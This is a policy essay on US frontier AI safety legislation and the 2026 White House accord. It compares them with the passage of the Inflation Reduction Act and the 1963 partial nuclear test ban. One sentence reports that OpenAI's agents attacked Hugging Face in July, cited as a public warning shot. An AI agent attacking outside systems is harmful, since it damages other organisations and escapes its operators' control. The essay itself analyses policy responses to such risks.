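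The June draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, as the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted. The July bill added the strongest provision, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. In a case like the June directive against Anthropic, officials acting on those grounds would have to state a danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and they could restrict Americans'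 use as well as foreigners'.

In exchange, the June draft would have overridden every state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Rep. Lori Trahan's home state. The July bill narrowed the preemption clause to transparency, audits, verification and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and it expressly spares laws that protect minors. In a press release, Trahan credited that change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Carson's group still called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

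The narrower clause leaves popular state laws alone and overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a division similar to the one in Trump's December 2025 order. Unlike the order, this bill would replace the state duties with stronger federal ones. States could no longer add to those duties, which matters if a later Commerce Department enforces them weakly, though the bill does let state attorneys general opt in and sue for violations.

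Other bills in Congress had similar aims. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would apply before developers deploy a system. The "kill switch" bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was drafting a bill with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had not published a text as of mid-September.

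None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracker's entry from September, shows that the bill went to two House committees in July. Like the job bills, these bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

### What the companies promised the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the federal measure closest to the safety movement's requests that anyone has actually agreed to. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls:

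- The company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models in training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

Trump's AI "constitution" mentions alignment and models hacking into systems, so it covers both misuse and part of the concern about losing control of AI. Its stated purpose is to build trust with customers and the public, and Trump presented it as self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures.

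The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some on 3 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The list of companies now names SpaceX, where earlier reports named xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

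These auditors will start about a year before the ones Illinois requires, which is an advantage if dangerous systems are close. But a company that misses a deadline pays no fine, and the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish redacted versions of the reports and bar them from hiring an auditor with a financial interest in the company.

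An older voluntary scheme covers government testing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to plan for giving the government up to 30 days of early access to new models under Trump's June order. It also noted that Biden had secured voluntary commitments on testing in 2023. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what developers have agreed to.

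Murray Edelman's warning about symbolic laws applies to the accord, even though the accord addresses the original concern, catastrophic risk. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If legislators share Sacks's view, they could accept a promise about catastrophic risk in place of a law, even if no popular subject played a part. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so a sponsor could also present the FRONTIER Act as a way to make the promises binding.

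### Why there is still no federal law

Lobbying, the usual explanation, accounts well for what the laws contain but doesn't alone explain why Congress passed nothing. The final laws in California, New York and Illinois were easier on companies than earlier versions. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million and made Bores its first target. But all three states still passed laws, and the industry is divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists industry groups among the FRONTIER Act's supporters.

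The president's opposition explains more of the gap between the states and Washington. A governor can sign a frontier AI law that Trump dislikes, but Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Trump at first resisted even voluntary measures. He called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier version of the June order, and Newsday quotes him saying he didn't want to "get in the way" of the US lead over China. He signed a revised order 12 days later without a ceremony. In September he called the danger a hoax, but within weeks he signed an accord about it. Evidently he objects most to legislation.

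The China frame may have done some harm here, since Trump gave it as his reason for the delay, but it did not stop the order.

Public alarm has had less effect than one might expect. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the following weeks leading researchers warned of existential risks. On 16 September Trahan and nine other House members of both parties wrote to the chamber's leaders, urging them to respond to these "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". This fits John Kingdon's idea of an open policy window, since the text was ready, the sponsors were willing and the problem was on the front pages. Yet only the accord went through, and it needed no votes. Illinois legislators acted without that alarm, sending SB 315 to the governor on 26 June, before the attack.

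Disagreement within each party also mattered. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted industry to regulate itself first. Cantwell wanted stronger federal standards but was not part of the Senate talks, even though she is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Trahan had to defend her choice of agency, and said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

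The clearest sign in these cases of a popular subject taking time from a bill on catastrophic risk comes from the Senate. Cruz, the committee's chairman, had scheduled a session on AI legislation for the weeks before the August recess. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. A Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act that same month.

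The evidence is not conclusive. Cruz, the committee's chairman, may have cited child safety because he lacked the votes, and in September he was still asking whether the two parties could agree. Negotiators still disagreed over testing, so the committee might have had little to vote on in the summer. Cruz also spoke in September of holding another session, but the midterm elections were close by then, and losing a few weeks can keep a bill from being taken up in a crowded year. Safety advocates' framing had little to do with the delay, since the children's bill had its own sponsors and a history going back to 2022, before ChatGPT.

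## Climate policy passed as industrial policy

American climate campaigners earlier faced the choice that AI safety advocates face now. In 2009 they asked Congress for a legal limit on carbon emissions and failed to get one. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained no such limit but offered hundreds of billions of dollars to people and companies that invested in clean energy. Its name did not mention the climate. Three years later a Republican Congress repealed much of it, so the case shows both what a broader frame can achieve and how long the gains can last.

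### The cap that failed

Under a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a fixed number of permits to emit carbon dioxide and lowers the number over time. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that can't. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill that would have used this system to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020.

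The bill died in the Senate. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames its supporters' strategy. She writes that business leaders and large environmental organisations negotiated a blueprint among themselves and counted on Republicans such as John McCain, who had sponsored carbon bills before. They had little organised support outside Washington when Tea Party protesters and well-funded advertisers attacked the bill that summer. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no version could get near the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

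The campaigners were already talking about jobs when they lost in 2009, so a switch from global warming to jobs doesn't explain their later win. The 2009 bill's official title listed creating clean energy jobs first, energy independence second and global warming third. Skocpol reports that consultants had environmentalists talk about "green jobs", public health and foreign oil during the fight. One environmental leader told her, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it." After the defeat, consultants urged even more of the same messaging.

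The cap was harder to disguise, because a cap works by making fossil energy more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office expected this one to cost the average household about $175 in 2020, and opponents called it an enormous tax. Montfort et al. (2023) describe a high enough carbon price as the best solution in theory, but say it often lacks public support, especially among conservatives. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) cite estimates that politics limits the carbon price to as little as $2 to $8 a ton, while each ton does about $185 of damage.

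### The bargain of 2022

Democrats tried again in 2021 with a much larger package of social and climate spending. One part would have paid electric utilities that raised their share of clean power fast enough and charged those that didn't. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, objected, and his colleagues dropped that part. That December he rejected the whole package. He agreed to a smaller one in July 2022, and Biden signed it on 16 August.

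In promoting the Act, Manchin stressed inflation, the deficit and energy security, while the White House talked about factories, union jobs and lower energy bills. Competition with China also helped, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) calls geopolitical rivalry the ballast for Biden's costly industrial policy. But the industrial frame was added to the climate frame and never replaced it. Campaigners celebrated the Act as the largest climate investment in American history, and Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, writes that it was "built, sold, and attacked" on those terms. A year after signing the Act, Biden said he wished he had given it another name, since it had less to do with inflation than with economic growth.

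The broader frame won no Republican votes for the Act in either chamber. At most, it won over Manchin, whose vote was essential because the Senate split 50–50 and Vice President Kamala Harris had to break the tie.

Senate voting rules explain much of the rest. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass the Senate by a simple majority. In 2009 the Senate had voted 67 to 31 against using it for cap and trade, which left that bill needing 60 votes. Reconciliation also favours certain instruments, because every provision has to change federal spending or revenue more than incidentally. Tax credits meet that test more easily than ordinary regulations, which generally fail it. A carbon tax would also have qualified, so the rules can't explain everything. The Act did include one narrow carbon price, a fee on methane that oil and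 gas companies leak.

### What the tax credits paid for

Most of the money went through the tax system. The owner of a new wind or solar farm could choose either a production credit, which paid $27.50 for each megawatt-hour of electricity over ten years, or an investment credit, which paid 30 percent of the cost of building. Other credits went to existing nuclear plants, companies that capture carbon dioxide and bury it, buyers of electric cars, and factories making parts such as solar cells and batteries.

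The bonuses reflect the industrial frame. A project that used American steel and iron, and enough American-made components, got 10 percent more on the production credit or an extra 10 percentage points on the investment credit. Projects in places that had depended on fossil fuels got a similar bonus. On a solar farm costing $100 million, the investment credit would be $30 million without a bonus, $40 million with one and $50 million with both.

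A solar panel made in Ohio avoids no more carbon than an imported one and often costs more. Someone who cared only about emissions would have spent the money for the Inflation Reduction Act's domestic content bonus on more panels. The bonus was meant to create jobs, make supply chains less dependent on China, and perhaps build a group of manufacturers who would defend the law.

A subsidy also cuts emissions differently from a price or cap on emissions. The table uses invented but plausible costs per megawatt-hour of electricity from existing coal and gas plants and a new wind farm.

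| Source | Carbon dioxide | Cost with no policy | With a $50 carbon price | With a $27.50 wind credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.0 tonne | $25 | $75 | $25 |
| Gas | 0.4 tonnes | $32 | $52 | $32 |
| New wind | 0 | $45 | $45 | $17.50 |

The carbon price and the credit both make wind the cheapest source. When the wind drops, the grid operator turns to gas first under the carbon price, and generating 100 megawatt-hours produces 40 tonnes of emissions. Under the credit, coal is still cheaper than gas, so generating the same electricity produces 100 tonnes. The carbon price also gives everyone a reason to use less electricity and raises revenue, while the credit makes electricity cheaper and costs the Treasury money. A cap goes further than either because it fixes total emissions, while a subsidy can't guarantee any particular level.

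Bermel's modelling of the power sector shows the same thing nationally. Tax credits mostly determine how much clean power companies build, and regulations mostly determine how long coal plants stay open. With both the Act and the Biden administration's power plant rules in place, coal capacity would have fallen from more than 200 gigawatts in 2021 to about 60 in 2030. With the rules gone and the credits reduced, more than 100 gigawatts would remain. The deepest cuts came from the rules, which the Environmental Protection Agency had issued separately under older law.

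### The price in oil and gas leases

Manchin also won concessions for fossil fuels. For ten years, the Interior Department could grant a right of way for wind or solar power on federal land only if it had held an onshore oil and gas lease sale in the previous 120 days and offered a minimum acreage over the previous year. It could issue a lease for offshore wind only if it had offered at least 60 million acres of seabed for oil and gas in the previous year. The Act also revived a large lease sale in the Gulf of Mexico that a judge had cancelled. Biden had promised during his campaign to end new drilling on federal land.

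So a law that cut emissions also required the government to offer land for oil and gas production. Climate campaigners could at least check whether the trade was worth it. The research firm Energy Innovation estimated in August 2022 that the rest of the Act would avoid at least 24 tonnes of emissions for every tonne that the oil and gas provisions added. That ratio might be too high, but it would have to be more than 24 times too high for the Act to raise emissions overall.

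### Projected cuts with and without the Act

Several groups modelled American emissions with and without the Act. The first two rows of the table are estimates that the consultancy Rhodium Group and Princeton's REPEAT Project published in August 2022. The third is from *Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023), which compares nine models, including those of Rhodium, REPEAT, the Electric Power Research Institute, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and Resources for the Future. Its range covers the models that include the whole economy.

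| Modellers | Cut by 2030 without the Act, from 2005 | With the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | 24–35% | 32–42% |
| REPEAT Project | 27% | 42% |
| Bistline and colleagues | 25–31% | 33–40% |

In the nine-model comparison, the Act increased the average projected emissions cut for 2030 from 28 to 37 percent. About two thirds of the additional cut came from electricity. No model reached the official target of at least 50 percent with the Act alone, but the gap narrowed from 1.0–1.6 billion tonnes a year to 0.5–1.1 billion. The credits cost taxpayers an average of $61 per tonne avoided, about a third of the damage estimate that Gazmararian and colleagues cite.

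Bistline and colleagues write that these results are not predictions, and actual progress had fallen short of them even before any repeal. Bermel writes that clean energy construction set records in the two years after the Act passed but was still below what modellers had expected. Part of the problem was a shortage of power lines, which money could not fix. The REPEAT Project had estimated that 80 percent of the Act's 2030 benefit would be lost if the transmission network kept growing by only 1 percent a year, and recent transmission construction has been the slowest since 2010.

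Even so, the Act addressed climate change, and it probably did not displace a better policy. A carbon price had failed when Democrats held 59 or 60 Senate seats, so it was unlikely to pass when they held 50, and Manchin had already rejected the payments and charges for utilities.

### Whether voters liked the bundle

The academic case for combining climate and economic policy predates the Act. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) argued that fossil fuel companies would describe any climate reform as harmful to ordinary families, so reformers should include benefits for those families. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports the experiment behind this advice. The researchers showed 2,476 Americans pairs of policy packages, assembled at random from 40 possible measures, and asked which they preferred.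 This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each measure adds to a package's popularity.

Economic measures such as a job guarantee, unionised clean energy jobs and retraining for fossil fuel workers added an average of 12 percentage points to support for climate policy, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Protesters want justice*. Social measures such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage added 11. The economic measures did not reduce support among Republicans, but government health insurance and free college did.

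A later experiment found no such gain. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked 2,521 adults about four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement. Some saw the policies alone, and others saw each one paired with an additional measure. The table shows how pairing changed average support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

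| Added measure | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 |
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice | −0.05 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant. The pause on regulations was meant to attract conservatives, but it didn't, and it lowered support by about 0.12 among most groups of liberals. The social justice measures likewise lowered support among conservatives without raising it among liberals. People seem to notice the part of a package they dislike more than the part they like.

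The two experiments tested different things. If adding a job guarantee makes a climate package more popular, respondents may simply want a job guarantee. That helps pass the package, but it is weak evidence of support for the climate part. Marshall and colleagues' pairs seem closer to the question an AI advocate has to answer, which is whether people who are lukewarm about audits of frontier models would accept them alongside something else. Neither experiment includes the fight over a real bill, in which a policy's name can affect support. When researchers described a bundled climate policy to 1,203 residents of the rural West as "the Green New Deal", support fell by 9.1 points.

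Bergquist and colleagues also found a limit to the appeal of combined packages. In their May 2020 survey on pandemic relief spending, packages with money for wind and solar power did 8.5 points better than packages without it. But when asked directly, 58 percent of the same respondents wanted Congress to deal with relief alone (Equitable Growth's *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages* reports both results). People can like a combined package and still suspect that one cause is being paid for at the expense of the other.

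In a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll in July 2023, 71 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the Inflation Reduction Act. Tax credits for companies are easy to overlook, since a homeowner whose electricity comes from a subsidised wind farm isn't told about the subsidy. The Act's popularity therefore had little to do with its passage, and there was no large group of grateful voters to defend it when the government changed.

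### What the 2025 budget law took away

Companies had put roughly three quarters of the announced factory investment in districts with Republican representatives, and campaigners hoped the local benefits would build support there for keeping the energy credits. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter in support of the credits. The first House draft cut many of them anyway. According to Rhodium Group's *Ways and Means Brings the Hammer Down on Energy Credits* (2025), these included some that had won Republican support in the preceding months. The final One Big Beautiful Bill Act passed the House by 218 votes to 214 on 3 July 2025. Almost all of the letter's signatories voted for it, although two more defections would have defeated it.

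Passing climate policy as industrial policy did have some benefit. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026), congressional Republicans saved many of the tax credits, when early proposals would have ended them all.

| Part of the 2022 Act | After July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar credits | Only for projects begun by early July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
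| Electric car credits for buyers | Ended in September 2025 |
| Battery storage, geothermal and nuclear credits | Continue into the 2030s |
| Credits for factories | Mostly continue, with tighter limits on Chinese involvement |
| Methane fee | Postponed to 2034 |
| Grants and loans | Mostly rescinded |

The parts of the Act that survived were those that fit the industrial frame best, such as batteries, nuclear power and factories. Wind, solar and electric cars, which had become symbols of the Democrats' climate policy and which Trump had campaigned against, fared worse. That suggests the frame protected some of the Act, though nuclear and geothermal power may always have had Republican support and may have kept their credits under any description. The promise of cheaper energy protected very little. Scientific American's *Higher Bills, Hotter Planet* reports Rhodium Group's estimate that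 the 2025 law will raise average household energy spending by $78 to $192 by 2035.

Projections for 2035 changed by very different amounts depending on the model. The Roosevelt Institute compares three:

| Modellers | Cut by 2035 under Biden's policies, from 2005 | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton's ZERO Lab | 40–44% | 25% |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% |
| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% |

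C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) puts the increase at 470 million tons by 2035, which is towards the middle of these.

Bermel takes a more optimistic view of the same events. She compares the old and new policies and finds that 74 percent of the new clean generating capacity and 67 percent of the power sector's emission cuts between 2025 and 2035 remain. But she acknowledges that she counts everything since 2021, including what cheap solar panels and state laws would have brought about without the Act, so the surviving share of the Act's own effect must be smaller. In 2023, Bistline and colleagues projected that the 2035 cut would be 27 to 35 percent without the Act. Two of the three new projections are within or below that range, although the newer models make different assumptions about demand and regulation. *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill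 Act* (Bistline, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later review by some of the same modellers, also finds that outcomes have moved back towards the case without the Act.

Companies cancelled $57 billion of clean energy investment in 2025, up from $11 billion in 2023. Of the investment cancelled since the law passed, 64 percent had lost some or all of its subsidy. Still, about half of new projects are going ahead without the full credits, partly because factories that the Act helped pay for are still standing.

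The repeal also undercuts the idea that limits last longer than subsidies. The administration also undid the power plant rules, which would have cut emissions most, and it needed no vote in Congress to start. The tax credits were weaker but harder to remove, and Bermel now treats the surviving ones as a base to build on.

She also writes that many Republican leaders turned against clean energy after the Act passed, and then against new power lines, which made talks on faster permits harder in 2024. She thinks those talks mattered more than the credits, because the lack of permits and power lines limits how fast anyone can build. Since the wind and solar credits began to phase out, some of the same Republicans have come back to the subject. This is the best evidence in the climate case that passing one measure made a later one harder to pass. But the cause seems to be the party-line vote and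 the parties' rivalry over climate rather than the industrial framing, which should have provoked Republicans less than an openly environmental one.

### What carries over to AI

Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same good whether a company does it for profit or on principle. Campaigners could therefore accept almost any ally, whatever the motive, and count the tonnes avoided afterwards. But the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, replying to Skocpol in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, argued that although partial measures had helped in health care, they might not be enough for global warming, because time was limited.

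Half-measures against AI catastrophe can achieve far less than half the benefit of full ones. Wind power replaces coal power because customers can't tell the two kinds of electricity apart. Government funding for safer AI doesn't replace dangerous AI in the same way, because a company can accept money for alignment research and use the rest of its budget to train a more dangerous model. Gaps in coverage also matter more for AI than for climate. If a law requires approval for large training runs in nine data centres out of ten, a developer can use the tenth, and the law achieves almost nothing. Exempting a tenth of power plants would only weaken a climate law.

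This doesn't apply to every AI measure. Chip controls may help a little by keeping a few developers out, and a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon reduces misuse whatever its owner's motive. Loss of control is harder to prevent, since one developer outside the law may be enough to cause it.

Energy Innovation could compare the emissions the climate law would avoid with those its oil and gas concessions would add, 24 tonnes to one. An AI advocate who is offered federal audits in return for accepting an override of state laws has no common unit for comparing the two, so a bad trade could go unnoticed for years.

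Industrial policy for AI would also create different allies than climate subsidies do. Makers of batteries and solar panels earn more as emissions fall, so subsidising them creates lobbyists for cutting emissions. The obvious beneficiaries in AI are chipmakers and data centre builders, who earn more as frontier development speeds up. Companies that audit models or make chips harder to steal would be closer to the solar manufacturers, and advocates could reasonably ask for public money to expand them. Auditors whose contracts depended on an audit requirement would have a reason to defend it. But the industry is very small, and few members of Congress have such a company in their district.

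The 2022 Act's route through Congress is also mostly closed to AI safety rules. The Act needed only 50 senators and the vice president because it dealt with taxes and spending. Sponsors of a moratorium on state AI laws got it into the 2025 budget bill only by tying it to federal broadband money, and senators later removed it. A requirement to test frontier models would barely affect the budget, so the Senate's rules would probably keep it out of reconciliation. It would then need 60 votes, which the 2009 climate bill never had.

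## Nuclear fallout and the 1963 test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing had a more mixed result than the Inflation Reduction Act, which cut the emissions that climate campaigners cared about even though its sponsors often talked about other things. The campaign's leaders feared nuclear war, but much of their support came from people alarmed by fallout, the radioactive debris that test explosions scatter. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Fallout then declined, but the two superpowers tested more bombs after the treaty than before it, and the protest movement shrank to almost nothing.

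### Fear of fallout

A large nuclear explosion in the open air throws debris high into the atmosphere, where winds carry it around the world before it comes down over months or years. The debris includes strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and the strontium settles in their bones and teeth.

American tests in the Pacific in 1954 first made fallout a public scandal. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that they spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. In December 1958 doctors and scientists in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure the strontium in them. By 1959 strontium-90 was appearing in American wheat and milk.

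The most important American campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), wanted to end the arms race as a whole. One of its best-known advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to extend the testing moratorium that began in 1958.

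Scientists such as Linus Pauling and Barry Commoner believed that fallout would cause leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage, so it was more than a slogan chosen for its appeal. But it was a different concern from nuclear war, and a test ban appealed to people with either concern. Arms control advocates wanted a ban because, as War on the Rocks' *Trump’s Nuclear Test Would Risk Everything to Gain Nothing* explains, countries can develop new and better bombs only by testing them. *Political Fallout*, by the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, describes how the ban was first proposed for arms control and also became a measure against pollution.

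In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem, so campaigners did not need fallout to make people afraid of war. Fallout gave campaigners a current harm to point to and something specific to ask governments to stop.

### How testing moved underground

As long as every test produced fallout, a campaign to stop fallout was also a campaign to stop testing. Opponents of a ban found ways to separate the two goals. Higuchi writes that they adopted the language of pollution and promised a "clean bomb". During the testing halt that began in 1958, American opponents of arms control developed techniques for exploding bombs underground, which would contain the fallout and let the tests continue.

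Diplomats had another reason to leave underground tests out. The three governments had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958, and most of the unsolved problems concerned verification. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air or under water from far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted the right to send inspectors. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The Hoover Institution adds that Moscow expected the United States and Britain to have a technical advantage in underground testing.

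Both superpowers had resumed testing by then, and 1962 was the busiest year of testing, with 178 explosions worldwide. In October the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war, which gave the talks new urgency. Norman Cousins, the co-chairman of SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new negotiations. The two governments agreed to the partial ban within weeks.

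Several officials later gave the public much of the credit for the treaty. Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, quotes Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who agreed that world opinion was the main cause. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mainly credited SANE, Pauling and the group Women Strike for Peace. Wittner sympathizes with the protesters, but Eisenhower also felt public pressure in 1957, when he said that the government could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The missile crisis probably explains the treaty's timing better than protest does, but protest helps explain its contents, since the ban covered almost exactly the tests that caused fallout.

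In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy gave four reasons for supporting the treaty: less tension with the Soviet Union, less fallout, fewer countries with nuclear weapons and a slower arms race. He also acknowledged that it would not reduce stockpiles, stop the production of weapons or restrict their use in war.

The treaty still had to get through the Senate, where the support of the military chiefs mattered a great deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that they set four conditions:

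- an aggressive programme of nuclear tests, which now had to be underground;
- continued support for the weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- better monitoring of other countries' explosions.

The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, 14 votes more than the two-thirds it needed. The first condition resembles the oil and gas leases in the Inflation Reduction Act, because supporters won votes by agreeing to more of what many of them opposed.

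### Fallout and tests before and after

The treaty worked very well against fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, estimates that the average person's yearly dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 by the 1990s, a fall of about 95 percent. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so the peak added only about 5 percent to the average dose. People living downwind of test sites received far more. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Underground tests have only occasionally released radioactive material.

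The record on testing itself is very different. These figures come from the yearly counts in Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Country | Tests not underground, to 1963 | Underground tests, to 1963 | Underground tests, after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |

The United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before, and the Soviet Union more than twice as many. The later period was longer, but the yearly average also rose, from 18 tests to 24 in the United States and from 15 to 18 in the Soviet Union, counting up to their last tests in the early 1990s. Neither country came close to its 1962 total again, so the treaty may have kept testing below what it would otherwise have been. But it did not stop the development of new weapons. Boyer notes that the United States went on to build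 missiles that could each carry up to 16 warheads, aimed at separate targets. In 1975, the physicist and arms control specialist Bernard Feld concluded that the treaty had been an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

### The movement after the treaty

Boyer describes how quickly public interest faded. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965.

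Wittner gives three reasons for the decline: activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning; many of them, like the wider public, believed that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the nuclear crisis; and the Vietnam War drew others away. Boyer adds that deterrence theory made large arsenals seem safer, and that enthusiasm for nuclear power led people to view atomic energy more favorably.

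The Vietnam War clearly did a lot of the damage. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam, and in 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. But the student union collapsed almost a year before the main American escalation in February 1965. The effect of the easing of tension after the missile crisis is harder to separate from the treaty's, because the crisis and the treaty came within a year of each other. The two effects can't be separated using the polls either, which were six years apart.

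The best direct evidence that the treaty itself reassured activists comes from Students for a Democratic Society, the radical group that many student peace campaigners joined. Its 1963 manifesto cited the treaty as a sign that the government sincerely wanted to avoid nuclear war, and the group put its energy into other causes. These radicals distrusted Kennedy on most subjects, but they became complacent about nuclear war even though he had warned in his address that there was "no cause for complacence".

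Moving the tests underground also made them less noticeable. A parent who had worried about strontium in milk no longer had an obvious reason to write to a senator. Higuchi argues that underground testing hid the arms race's harm to health and the environment from the public. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank made a similar point about missiles in 1967, writing that people scarcely think of them because they "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled".

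This apathy may have mattered in August 1969, when the Senate narrowly approved a missile defense system that critics expected to speed up the arms race. Some activists protested, but Boyer found that the debate was mainly among strategists, arms control specialists and a few columnists. A movement as large as the one in 1962 might have changed the outcome. Three years later the superpowers agreed to limit such systems anyway.

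The decline lasted about fifteen years. Wittner attributes the revival in the late 1970s to the end of the Vietnam War, the return of the Cold War and radioactive contamination, this time from nuclear power plants. The new movement went beyond contamination and demanded that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls showed 70 to 80 percent support for this "freeze". In June 1982 nearly a million people joined a rally in New York, far more than any American protest against fallout had drawn. So the partial win of 1963 made later action harder only temporarily.

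### Whether a stronger treaty was possible

A complete ban was probably out of reach in 1963, because the two sides had not agreed on inspections and the American military chiefs wanted more tests. In 1999, after the Cold War had ended, the Senate rejected a complete ban negotiated earlier that decade. Detection is still disputed. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* describes an American claim that China secretly tested in 2020, and the difficulty of telling a very small test from a permitted experiment.

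A ban that also covered large underground tests looks more plausible. Seismographs can detect a large underground explosion from far away, and in February 1960 the United States had proposed banning underground tests above a certain seismic magnitude. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By then they had been testing larger weapons underground for a decade.

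The fallout frame probably did its greatest harm here. A treaty that still allowed large underground tests fully met the public's main complaint, so politicians in 1963 had little to gain by holding out for more. However, nobody can show that Khrushchev or the American military chiefs would have accepted a limit on those tests, so this harm is possible but not established.

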